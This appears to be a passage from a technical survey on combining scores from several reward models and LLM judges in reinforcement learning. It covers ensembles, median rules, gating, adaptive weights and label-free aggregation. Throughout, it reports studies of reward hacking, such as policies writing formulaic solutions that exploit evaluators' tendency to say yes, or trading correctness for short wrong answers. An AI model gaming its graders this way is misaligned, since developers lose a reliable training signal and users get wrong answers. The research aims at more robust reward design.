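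The rules differed less when Coste and colleagues counted how often each final policy beat one trained or selected with a single reward model. For best-of-K with noisy labels and mid-sized reward models, the mean won 57.8% of comparisons, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%. In reinforcement learning with the largest reward models, the mean won 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%. The choice of rule seems to matter more when the policy is being trained, though the standard deviations in the reinforcement learning results were around three points.

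These results are encouraging, but the setting was favourable. A model supplied all the preferences, so there were no human biases for the reward models to share. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences, tried the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation and the minimum, and found that the minimum worked worst.

### Averaging the models instead of their scores

Running five reward models on every answer takes five times as much compute as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by fine-tuning several reward models and then averaging their corresponding parameters to make a single network.

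Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless network. Averaging reward models works because of *linear mode connectivity*: if two networks start from the same pretrained model, the networks on the straight line between their parameters tend to work well too. The reward models therefore have to share their pretraining, which rules out the more varied ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

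Merging the parameters also discards the individual scores. A merged model gives answer B a single score that doesn't show that a grader scored it low, which rules out taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement. *UMM-RM* (2025), which also merges parts of a reward model, describes more efficient ensembles that keep separate scores, such as several small output layers on one shared network.

### When a grader malfunctions

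LLM judges sometimes fail in ways that have little to do with judgement, by refusing to answer or returning text that the scoring program can't read. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that 13 open-weight judges returned unreadable output for an average of 0.6% of samples on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. The smallest judge failed on 33% of the samples from a multilingual benchmark. Their scoring program, like many others, recorded such failures as zeros.

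Their main theoretical point concerns the mean. Let q be the true quality, and suppose grader j fails with probability αⱼ and then gives a score of μⱼ on average. If the graders are otherwise unbiased, the expected error of the mean is

(1/J) · Σⱼ αⱼ(μⱼ − q).

A single faulty grader can push the mean off by any amount B if its faulty scores average q + JB/α. Adding more graders doesn't prevent this, because the faulty scores can always be larger.

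That argument applies only to unbounded scores. If the program clips every score to the range from 0 to 1, one grader out of three can't move the mean by more than a third. Clipping is easy and worth doing whenever judges' scores are averaged. But reward models produce unbounded scores, and a shift of a third of the scale can still easily change the ranking of two answers.

In GRPO, one erroneously high score also affects the other answers in its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes how such a score raises the group's average and standard deviation, so that good answers fall below the average. Suppose a program reads one judge's 0.95 as 95. In a group of four, if each answer's difference from the average is divided by the standard deviation, the affected answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each. The differences among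 those three then have almost no effect on the update.

Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the *geometric median*. For graders that give a single number, this is the ordinary median. For graders that score several attributes, it is the point with the smallest total distance to all the graders' score vectors. The program finds this point by repeatedly taking a weighted average of the vectors, giving less weight to those far from the current estimate. Suppose the true scores for two attributes are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a faulty grader returns 0 and 5. Each score is possible on its own, but the pair is far from the other graders' scores, so it gets little weight.

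They tested panels of three judges by replacing a share of the scores with faulty ones and measuring the error against reference labels:

| Type of fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Each attribute randomly set to its lowest or highest value, in 30% of cases | Error 1.18 instead of about 1.45 for the mean, a reduction of 19% with the same judges |
| Extreme values far outside the scale, in 40% of cases | Error about 9 instead of about 4,950 |
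| All zeros, or the true scores inverted | Little difference from the mean |
| Small unbiased noise | The mean is slightly better |
| No faults added | Error at most 6.4% higher than for the mean, and typically 0.9% higher |

The 19% figure is the most informative, because clipping would remove most of the very large gain in the second row. The median does only slightly worse on clean scores, so it is a reasonable default for judges that often malfunction. However, Acharya and colleagues inserted the faults at random and did not train a policy. A median of three tolerates one bad score, and random faults rarely affect two judges at once. A policy in training will tend to find answers that two judges overrate, because those answers earn a high reward.

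### A policy that learned to satisfy four graders

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, studied what happens when training continues against a panel. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems. The evaluator received each problem and solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". In the first experiment, the evaluator was the model being trained, with its current parameters.

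At first, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a comparison run that used the true answers. Replacing the live evaluator with a frozen copy of the starting model made little difference. With SmolLM3 or Gemma 3, two of the other models tested, as the frozen evaluator, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

Rentschler and Roberts then let the self-grading run continue long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to write formulaic solutions that repeated the final answer or declared it the only logical conclusion. The researchers think these phrases exploited *acquiescence bias*, a tendency to say yes.

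The next experiment used four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of their four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy still eventually collapsed. The policy had found templates that most evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

Averaging logarithms is stricter than averaging probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.73. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.46, or 0.17 if the fourth probability is 0.001. One firm "No" was therefore close to a veto, so the collapse is more telling than it would be with an ordinary average. Taking the minimum might have delayed the collapse, since the templates convinced most evaluators but not necessarily all, but the experiment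 used only the logarithmic average. The panel was also not fully separate from the policy, because one of its four members changed with every training step.

A small number of known answers did help. For a random share of the prompts, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the text that the evaluator read before judging the solution. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended run with known answers for 10% of the prompts, and declined only slightly with 1%.

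Surprisingly, 1% was enough. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. GRPO may offer another explanation. Once the evaluator accepts nearly every answer, the answers in an ordinary group get almost equal rewards and their advantages shrink towards zero. The few prompts with known answers still reward correct answers more than wrong ones, so they could supply much of the remaining training signal. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and the result comes from one small policy on problems with a single numerical answer. Stopping early also prevented the collapse, but choosing when to stop required measuring accuracy, which also takes known answers.

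### When graders disagree for innocent reasons

Graders may disagree because the question is ambiguous, one grader doesn't know the subject, or the answer has an unusual format. Conservative rules treat disagreement as a warning, so they often give false warnings.

Some standard results for the normal distribution show the cost. Suppose the graders' errors are independent, average zero and have variance 1:

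| Rule | Average error, 3 graders | Variance, 3 graders | Average error, 5 graders | Variance, 5 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | −0.85 | 0.56 | −1.16 | 0.45 |

Taking the minimum score loses much of the benefit of a larger panel. With five graders, the minimum is about as noisy as the median of three. It also understates quality, which is harmful because the shortfall grows with the graders' uncertainty instead of being the same for every answer. Suppose two answers both have a true quality of 0.7, and five graders' errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 on the first and 0.2 on the second. The expected minimum scores are about 0.68 and 0.47. A policy trained on the minimum would learn to avoid the second kind of answer, although it is just as good.

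Taking the minimum of several judges' scores makes the result vulnerable to malfunctions. If one judge fails to return a readable score on a third of multilingual samples, and the program records each failure as zero, those answers get a merged score of zero whatever their quality. A developer should therefore discard unreadable scores or ask the judge again before using the minimum or a disagreement penalty.

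A disagreement penalty with a small λ sacrifices less than taking the minimum score, but it also tends to hold the policy close to familiar answers. Hahami and colleagues show that uncertainty does not have to lead to caution. A Bayesian version of their argument, with no opponent, gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so disagreement *raises* the reward. The reason to penalize disagreement is that the policy searches for overrated answers. If a strong KL penalty limits that search, they argue, the plain mean is nearly optimal. They also mention sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge, which uses disagreement without penalizing it.

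Sometimes a grader has a good reason to consistently mark down a certain kind of answer. An accuracy grader might give a correct but unreadable explanation 0.95 while a grader with broader instructions gives it 0.3. Both scores may be right, in which case the panel is measuring two qualities. The developer then has to decide how to weigh accuracy against clarity, which none of these four rules can settle.

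## Merging scores for different qualities

Training can go wrong even when two graders score every answer accurately, if one measures correctness and the other brevity. The aggregator determines how much of one quality the policy can give up for a gain in the other, and training tends to find the easiest such trade.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that sacrificed correctness for format and length during mathematics training. The policy could earn one point each for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length, and its reward was the sum. Between steps 35 and 40, the reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The policy had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which the graders had scored accurately.

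### How the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) explains this failure with a simple model. A primary grader scores what the developer mainly wants, such as correctness, and an auxiliary grader scores something else, such as brevity. Each gives a score of 0 or 1. For a given prompt, the policy can aim for the primary reward or the auxiliary reward, or do something useless that earns neither.

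Two numbers describe the prompt. The *compatibility* η is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, and it is the same for both aims. The *success rate* ρ is the chance that an answer aiming for the primary reward earns it in the remaining cases. An answer aiming for the auxiliary reward always earns that reward. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

| Rewards earned | Aiming for the auxiliary reward | Aiming for the primary reward |
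|---|---|---|
| Both | η = 0.10 | η = 0.10 |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η = 0.90 | 0 |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ = 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09 |

The merged score of an answer with primary score p and auxiliary score a is f(p,a), so f(1,0) is the merged score of an answer that earns only the primary reward. A rule is *symmetric* if swapping the two scores never changes the result, which means f(1,0) = f(0,1), as with the plain average.

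Under a symmetric rule, both aims earn f(1,1) with probability η, so these cases cancel. In the other cases the auxiliary aim earns f(1,0) every time, while the primary aim earns it with probability ρ and otherwise gets f(0,0). The auxiliary aim is therefore ahead by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

For the average, f(1,0) is 0.5 and f(0,0) is 0, so the gap is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. The auxiliary aim has an expected reward of 0.55 and the primary aim 0.505.

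Li and colleagues prove that this small lead is enough for GRPO to move all the probability to the auxiliary aim, whatever the policy did at the start. The proof assumes that η and ρ are both below 1, and that the symmetric rule never lowers the merged score when a grader's score rises and gives a higher score for one success than for none. It follows the average update instead of the random updates of a real run. In one calculation, the policy began with 45% of its probability on the primary aim and 5% on the auxiliary one. The primary aim gained at first, but after about 10,000 updates the auxiliary aim had 99%. This shift can be far slower when η or ρ is close to 1, so a real run may end before it happens.

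Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If true quality is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity, the primary aim is worth 0.83 and the auxiliary aim 0.19. With general weights w_P and w_A, the takeover is harmful whenever ρw_P exceeds w_A.

A developer who uses an equal-weight sum has written down the wrong preference, since the sum values a short wrong answer as highly as a long correct one. But writing down the right preference doesn't reliably prevent the collapse.

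### Why a smaller weight only delays the collapse

With reward weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rewards in the example are the same 0.83 and 0.19, so training should strongly favor the primary aim. But on hard prompts, GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight.

Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers to a problem, two of them short. With a brevity weight of w, the two short answers score w and the other six score 0. The average is w/4 and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so each short answer has an advantage of 0.75w/0.433w = 1.73. Because w cancels, a brevity weight of 0.001 pushes the policy towards short wrong answers as hard as a weight of 0.5 would.

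Li and colleagues computed the largest safe auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, for prompts on which no answer can earn both rewards (η = 0):

| Success rate ρ | Policy starts 85% on the primary aim | Policy starts 60% on the auxiliary aim | No division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.3 |

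A zero means that even a ratio of 0.001 was unsafe. Training data normally mixes easy and hard problems, and a single weight has to work for all of them.

Li and colleagues trained models with a deliberately flawed auxiliary reward for negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. On Qwen3-1.7B, they tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2–3% accuracy, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. On the larger Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 prevented this collapse for all 500 steps, but the same weight failed when the auxiliary reward was for brevity. A run may also look stable only because it was too short. Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on the plain sum of the correctness and negative-answer rewards, matched correctness-only training for most of its run and then fell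 to 4% accuracy.

Developers use such weights. For example, *MR. Judge* (2025) trained a judge with GRPO on a reward of 0.9 times accuracy plus 0.1 times format. The danger is smaller there because a correct judgement can easily have the right format too.

Judging by the last column of the table, a simple alternative is to drop the division and keep the small weight. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 would then be safe for any ρ above about 0.11. Li and colleagues did not test this more promising combination. They tested GRPO without the division only with equal weights, and it collapsed on both Qwen models, as their theory predicts.

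### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues' remedy, *trust-anchored gating*, is to pay the auxiliary reward only when the answer has earned the primary one. With R_P and R_A for the two scores, the merged reward is

R_P · (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. In the earlier example, the primary aim now has an expected reward of 0.505 and the auxiliary aim 0.10. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from their length. Li and colleagues prove that, in their two-grader model, GRPO's average updates now lead to the primary aim from any start, for any positive λ, provided that η is below 1 and the primary task is sometimes achievable.

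The idea of a gate predates Li and colleagues, who add the proof and a way of choosing the primary grader. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe earlier work that gives an easy reward only once a harder one passes a threshold. They too found that this protected the harder goal better than a larger weight did.

Their main experiments trained two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems, with an exact check of the final answer as the primary grader. The brevity grader rewarded answers under 200 tokens. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that the policy solves at least once in four attempts:

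| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain average | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Constraint on the auxiliary reward | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Each grader normalised separately | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
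| Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the plain average and the brevity grader, Qwen3-4B ended up writing nine-token answers containing only a guess. With gating, its answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than after training on correctness alone, and 33% were both correct and short, compared with 12%.

A KL penalty could not replace gating. When added to the plain average, a weak penalty did not prevent the collapse, and a strong one kept the policy from learning much.

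The results were similar for programming, where the primary grader was a set of unit tests and the auxiliary grader rewarded fast programs. Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.350 with the plain average and 0.595 with gating. Gating also produced slightly faster programs than training on correctness alone. When the auxiliary grader instead rewarded programs that exit almost immediately, which no correct program did, pass@4 was 0.108 with the plain average and 0.585 with gating.

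Gating lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 by about five points in the brevity experiment. After gated training, 39% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. Most of these short wrong answers must have replaced long wrong ones, since overall accuracy fell only from 31.0% to 28.2%, but the model had evidently learned to be brief even when brevity earned no reward.

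Gating's advantage was also smaller on the Llama models with a brevity reward. Gating reached accuracies of 65.7% and 62.7%, while some of the simpler rules reached 55–62%. Training on correctness alone reached 76.6% on both models, so every rule that achieved brevity there substantially reduced accuracy.

### Choosing the primary grader by a trial run

Gating requires the developer to decide which grader comes first. Li and colleagues call this grader the anchor, although it is part of the reward and not an outside check on it. To choose it, they train a copy of the starting policy on each grader alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved. They pick the grader whose copy moved least, discard the copies, and start the real run from the original policy.

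They reason that an exploitable grader draws the policy towards strange behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. To detect this, they sample answers from the trained copy and measure the KL divergence per token, which is the average log ratio of each token's probability under the copy to its probability under the starting model. Sampling from the copy matters because the starting model's answers would hardly ever contain the new behaviour. If a copy puts 5% of its probability on a new behaviour and otherwise stays the same, the divergence measured on the starting model's answers is at most 0.051, however bizarre the behaviour, while the divergence measured on the copy's answers has no such limit.

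In all eight combinations of Qwen model and task, the copy trained on correctness moved least, and the auxiliary copies moved 2.8 to 23 times as far. For Qwen3-4B, measuring in the other direction would have led to choosing brevity over correctness.

### When gating could fail

The proof covers two graders that give only 0 or 1. Gating also worked in an experiment with three such graders, where Qwen3-4B kept 45.2% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for the plain average and 50.3% for correctness alone. Scores between 0 and 1 are a more serious problem. With λ = 1, a short answer that the primary grader scores 0.6 gets a merged reward of 0.6, while a long answer that it scores 0.9 gets 0.45. Brevity doubles the reward, so the policy can again raise its reward by giving up quality. A developer whose primary grader is a reward model would need a small λ or a threshold below which the auxiliary reward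 is zero, and the proof covers neither.

All of these experiments had an exact primary grader. With an LLM judge instead, a confident wrong answer that fooled the judge would earn both the primary reward and the brevity bonus. Gating stops the policy from neglecting the primary grader but does not discourage answers that the grader wrongly rewards. A panel of correctness graders could supply the primary score, but its members could still make the same errors. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that gating does not handle tasks with several equally important goals, such as medical advice that has to be both accurate and understandable.

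Small drift is the weakest assumption. A useless grader that gives every answer the same score would win the trial, because it produces no advantages and therefore no drift. A grader whose reward the policy hardly ever earns would also do well, because the policy would barely change in 300 steps. The trial can also go wrong when the copies are fully trained. In Li and colleagues' three-option model, a fully trained copy's drift is −log p, where p is the probability that the starting policy gave to the behaviour. If the starting policy exploits a loophole in 30% of its answers and solves the task in 2%, the drifts are 1.2 and 3.9, so the loophole becomes the primary goal.

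The evidence is somewhat more favorable than this calculation suggests. In the experiment that rewarded programs for exiting at once, 64% of the starting 1.7-billion-parameter model's programs already did so, and the trial still selected correctness. But Li and colleagues knew the right choice in every case, and they say that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with true quality. The trial is best used as a check on a developer's own choice. If the grader the developer would put first causes the larger drift, the outputs of the copy trained on it are worth reading before the real run begins.

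### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues explain the failure differently. They argue that adding scores hides which grader an answer satisfied, since a correct answer with bad formatting and a wrong answer with good formatting both get one point. Easy rewards improve first, and once short wrong answers dominate the samples, few groups contain a correct answer for the policy to learn from. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the unequal difficulty of the rewards, which determines the direction in which the policy drifts. The two explanations are compatible, and the scarcity of correct answers that Yuan and colleagues describe helps explain why a collapsed policy doesn't recover.

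Their remedy keeps the weighted sum but recalculates the weights during training. A grader gets more weight if its scores are lower on average than the other graders' scores, vary a lot relative to their own average, or have stopped improving. The method turns each signal into a positive number, multiplies the three numbers for each grader, and rescales the results so that the weights average 1.

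This example uses only the signal for low scores, with Yuan and colleagues' default setting. If the average scores are 0.3 for accuracy and 1 for both format and length, the accuracy weight becomes 2.45 and the other two become 0.27 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.55 instead of 2, while a correct answer that fails the other two checks earns 2.45 instead of 1.

Qwen3-4B averaged 55.9% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks before training. Training with equal weights lowered this to 37.5%, and training with adaptive weights raised it to 60.7%. With adaptive weights, the format score was 70.2 instead of 94.4. A fixed weighting of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other scores gave an accuracy of 45.9%.

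The second task was to answer questions from retrieved documents, with one grader for correctness and one for citations. Weighting the two graders equally encouraged answers that cited the right document without answering the question. In one example, the document named the person asked about, but the policy described a government department instead. For Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive weights raised the correctness score from 37.4 to 65.7 and the citation score from 81.0 to 85.4.

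On open-ended prompts, the gain was only about half a point. The same reward model produced both the training rewards and these test scores, so the scores are weak evidence of true quality.

The main results come from single runs, so the details should be read with caution. Across twelve settings of the method's parameters, accuracy in mathematics ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%, and the default setting scored highest. Removing any one of the three signals lowered accuracy to between 56.2% and 57.1%, which is within that range. All twelve settings beat equal weights by a wide margin, so the evidence that the method helps is much stronger than the evidence that it needs all three signals.

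Adaptive weights also make the aggregator depend on the policy it scores. Weight moves to graders with low scores, so it doesn't inflate the combined score by favoring the most generous grader. However, a broken grader would gain weight if it scored everything low and erratically. So would Li and colleagues' flawed grader for negative answers, which a policy that solves the problems correctly satisfies only about 5% of the time. Yuan and colleagues assume that every grader deserves attention and say that their method does not validate the graders. The changing weights also make rewards from different training steps hard to compare, so a developer should record each grader's score separately.

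Neither paper tests the other's method. When one exact check clearly matters most, gating has stronger support because it gives no reward to answers that do well only on the auxiliary scores. Adaptive weights suit a developer who trusts all the graders and wants to balance them.

### Normalisation and constraints

Another common approach normalises each grader's scores within the group before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) quantifies how much more influence a grader has when its scores are more spread out. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with GRPO's advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

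Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese, using one grader for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. When each grader's scores were normalised separately, both scores rose slightly. A judge not used in training preferred the resulting model's translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

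Separate normalisation also preserves information that the sum discards, as *BalCapRL* (2026) proves for image captioning. Liu and colleagues give an example with two answers and two graders. If one answer satisfies neither grader, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it satisfies one grader or both. Separate normalisation gives it twice the advantage for satisfying both. They also report better results with separate normalisation than with ordinary GRPO in tool use, mathematics and programming.

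Yet separate normalisation collapsed in all of Li and colleagues' Qwen experiments. Putting two rewards on the same scale doesn't make them equally hard to earn. Their theorem doesn't cover this method, but their calculations suggest that, with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, it can keep a policy on the primary aim once η exceeds about 0.18. This may explain why it helped in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where Liu and colleagues' version with equal weights reached an accuracy of 52.5% instead of 37.5%. The length grader in that experiment gave full marks up to 2,800 tokens, so a correct answer could easily satisfy every grader. Li and colleagues' 200-token limit made that much harder.

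A constraint treats the graders unequally by maximising one score while requiring another to reach a minimum. Li and colleagues adapted a published method of this kind to maximise correctness while requiring at least half the answers to be short. The brevity weight started at 0.5, rose while too few answers were short and fell once enough were. It would have reached zero about twenty steps after the policy began writing only short answers, leaving correctness as the only reward. The policy still ended up giving bare guesses, probably because it no longer produced the longer solutions that could have earned more. The minimum applied to brevity, which was not at risk. Requiring a minimum level of correctness and rewarding brevity above it would be closer to gating, but Li and colleagues did not test that version.

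Li and colleagues mention mixtures of judges alongside constraints but do not test one. The effect of a mixture depends largely on how one judge's rejection changes the reward. If the rejection only subtracts from a sum, an answer can make up for it with high scores from the other judges. If it cancels the whole reward, the mixture works like a gate with several primary graders, which a developer with several essential goals would want.

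The results for the minimum show the risk of such a strict gate. The minimum rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, which the untrained Qwen3-4B produced 0.3% of the time. Bare guesses met both conditions about 20% of the time by the end of training, so guessing was probably the quickest way to get any reward. Gating avoided this problem by giving long correct answers half the reward. A developer with several essential goals would likewise need to reward partial success, without letting the policy get that reward by meeting only the easiest goal.

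## Fitting a learned aggregator on separate data

A developer can ask people to judge a sample of answers and fit the aggregator to their judgements, instead of guessing how much clarity is worth a small loss of accuracy. A fitted aggregator can also give more weight to accurate graders and correct for differences in how graders use their scales.

Fitting an aggregator is wasted effort if the graders are all similar. Five reward models trained on the same preferences will get nearly equal weights, and a plain mean weights them equally without any fitting. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, more elaborate combinations picked correct answers no more often than the mean did. Fitting is more promising when graders measure different things or differ greatly in reliability, and when the developer can afford labels.

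The work has five steps, all of which come before the policy's training:

1. Collect several answers to each of many prompts, mostly from the policy that is about to be trained.
2. Get a label for each answer from people or an exact check.
3. Score every answer with every grader, using the graders' final versions.
4. Fit a function from the scores to the labels.
5. Freeze the function.

Changing a judge's instructions after step 3 changes what its scores mean, so the developer would have to rescore the answers and refit the function.

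### Linear weights, curves and small networks

The simplest function is a weighted sum, b + w₁r₁ + … + w_J r_J, where r₁ to r_J are the graders' scores. Suppose two graders estimate the same quality without bias, and their errors are unrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. The best weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, which give a combined error variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for the plain mean.

If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The worse grader now helps estimate the error both graders share, and the formula subtracts part of that error. These weights are correct for the sample, but they would produce a bad reward, because the policy would earn more whenever the worse grader gave an answer a lower score. Forbidding negative weights avoids this problem but, in this example, raises the error variance from 0.8 to 1.

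A *generalised additive model* (GAM) replaces each weight with a smooth curve and adds the results to get b + s₁(r₁) + … + s_J(r_J). A curve can be steep in one part of the scale and flat in another, so a drop from "safe" to "slightly risky" can lower the total more than a drop from "very safe" to "safe". The developer can plot each curve and look for anything strange. But because the curves are added, a GAM can't make brevity count only when the answer is correct, which gating can do.

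A small neural network can learn such interactions, but it has more parameters and is harder to inspect. With ten graders, a weighted sum has 11 parameters, a GAM with 5 to 10 adjustable pieces per curve has roughly 50 to 100, and a network with one hidden layer of 32 to 128 units has 385 to 1,537. The number of labels limits the choice. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) concludes that adding a judge is worthwhile only if there are enough labels to learn what it contributes and further labels to confirm it.

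### Ten judges and fourteen simulated people

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared these models with fixed rules on 2,000 samples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and model answers. Ten LLM judges each scored every answer for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. A language model supplied the labels by giving each answer an overall score while playing a persona drawn at random from a set of fourteen, which included a child, a professor and a chief executive.

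The researchers fitted the aggregators on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. R² is the share of the variance in the overall scores that an aggregator predicts:

| Aggregator | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

Linear regression achieved more than half of the network's gain over the mean. The difference between the GAM and the network is too small to be meaningful on 400 test answers, so a developer would lose nothing here by choosing the GAM, which is easier to inspect.

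Changing the labels had a larger effect. When the label was the average of all fourteen personas instead of one drawn at random, the GAM's R² rose to 0.695. Part of that rise is automatic, because an average is less noisy and so easier to predict.

Sprejer and colleagues then distorted the judges' scores to make them too harsh, too generous or too close to the middle of the scale. The mean's R² fell by up to 40%, while the learned aggregators stayed fairly stable, the GAM most of all. This is weaker evidence for fitting than it appears, because all the distortions preserved each judge's ranking of the answers. If every judge adds a point to every score, the mean still picks the same answers, but its R² falls. The researchers attribute the stability to the learned models having estimated each judge's scale during fitting. That can help only with distortions already present at that point, and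 a frozen aggregator cannot adjust to a judge that becomes more generous later.

Bad training labels hurt the learned aggregators. The researchers replaced some of the personas with versions that consistently rated up to 2 points too high or too low, added random noise of 3 points, or compressed their ratings from a 0–10 scale to 2–8. Random noise did limited damage, and R² stayed above 0.50 when it affected 30% of the personas. When half of the personas were affected, consistent bias and compressed ratings pushed R² below 0.40, which is worse than the plain mean's 0.498. The plain mean uses no labels, so bad labels don't affect it.

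The experiment did not test the most worrying kind of contamination, in which the labels contain the same mistakes as the judges' scores. Its own labels may have had this problem, since a language model supplied all of them. If that model overrates confident wrong answers as the judges do, the aggregator learns to reward those answers and its R² goes up. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, and they did not check their results against human ratings.

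### Inferring quality without labels

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for working out how reliable raters are from their agreement alone in 1979. It estimates a *confusion matrix* for each rater, which is a table of how often the rater gives each verdict for each true answer. The algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between using the raters' estimated error rates to calculate the probable truth for each item and using those probabilities to estimate the error rates again.

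A small example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Judges A, B and C decide whether answers are correct, and they are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, whether the answer is correct or not. Let a = 2p − 1 for a judge with accuracy p. If the judges' errors are independent, two judges agree with probability

(1 + a₁a₂)/2.

A and B therefore agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If we know that the judges do better than chance, we can solve for their three accuracies from these percentages without any labels. The best vote weights each judge by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. This gives weights of 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.41 for C, so A outvotes B and C combined.

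If we replace B with a copy of C, the two copies are each right 60% of the time and always agree. The same equations now estimate the copies' accuracy at 100% and that of A, the best judge, at 58%, because the copies' shared errors count as evidence of accuracy.

Results with language models are accordingly mixed. In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025) found that Dawid and Skene's method beat majority voting on all three tasks. Their own method, which also uses the question to estimate each judge's reliability on it, did best on most of them. It still assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the question and the truth are known.

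Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, drop that assumption and model hidden influences, such as length, that sway many judges at once. One version, CARE-SVD, computes the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and inverts it. Each entry of the inverse Θ measures how closely two judges are linked once the scores of all the others are known. CARE-SVD then splits it into two parts:

Θ = S − L.

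The matrix S is sparse (most of its entries are zero) and holds direct links between particular judges. The matrix L is low-rank, so a few patterns account for all of it. Each pattern is a hidden influence on many judges. CARE-SVD assumes that the strongest pattern is quality and weights each judge by how closely it follows that pattern.

CARE-Tensor, the version for verdicts and preferences, uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no strong links between them. It then measures how scores from all three groups vary together, because covariances between pairs of judges can fit several explanations, while products of three scores fit only one under the method's assumptions.

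In one check of CARE-SVD, Zhao and colleagues took a panel of language models and two human raters and added a program that scored answers by length. The program had a weight of 0.10 on the pattern identified as quality and 0.74 on a second pattern. Both humans had weights of about 0.34 on the quality pattern and less than 0.08 on the second, so CARE-SVD had largely separated length from quality.

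The table shows how often each method matched the human label on six datasets:

| Dataset | Mean | Dawid and Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, preferred answer | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments, toxicity | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
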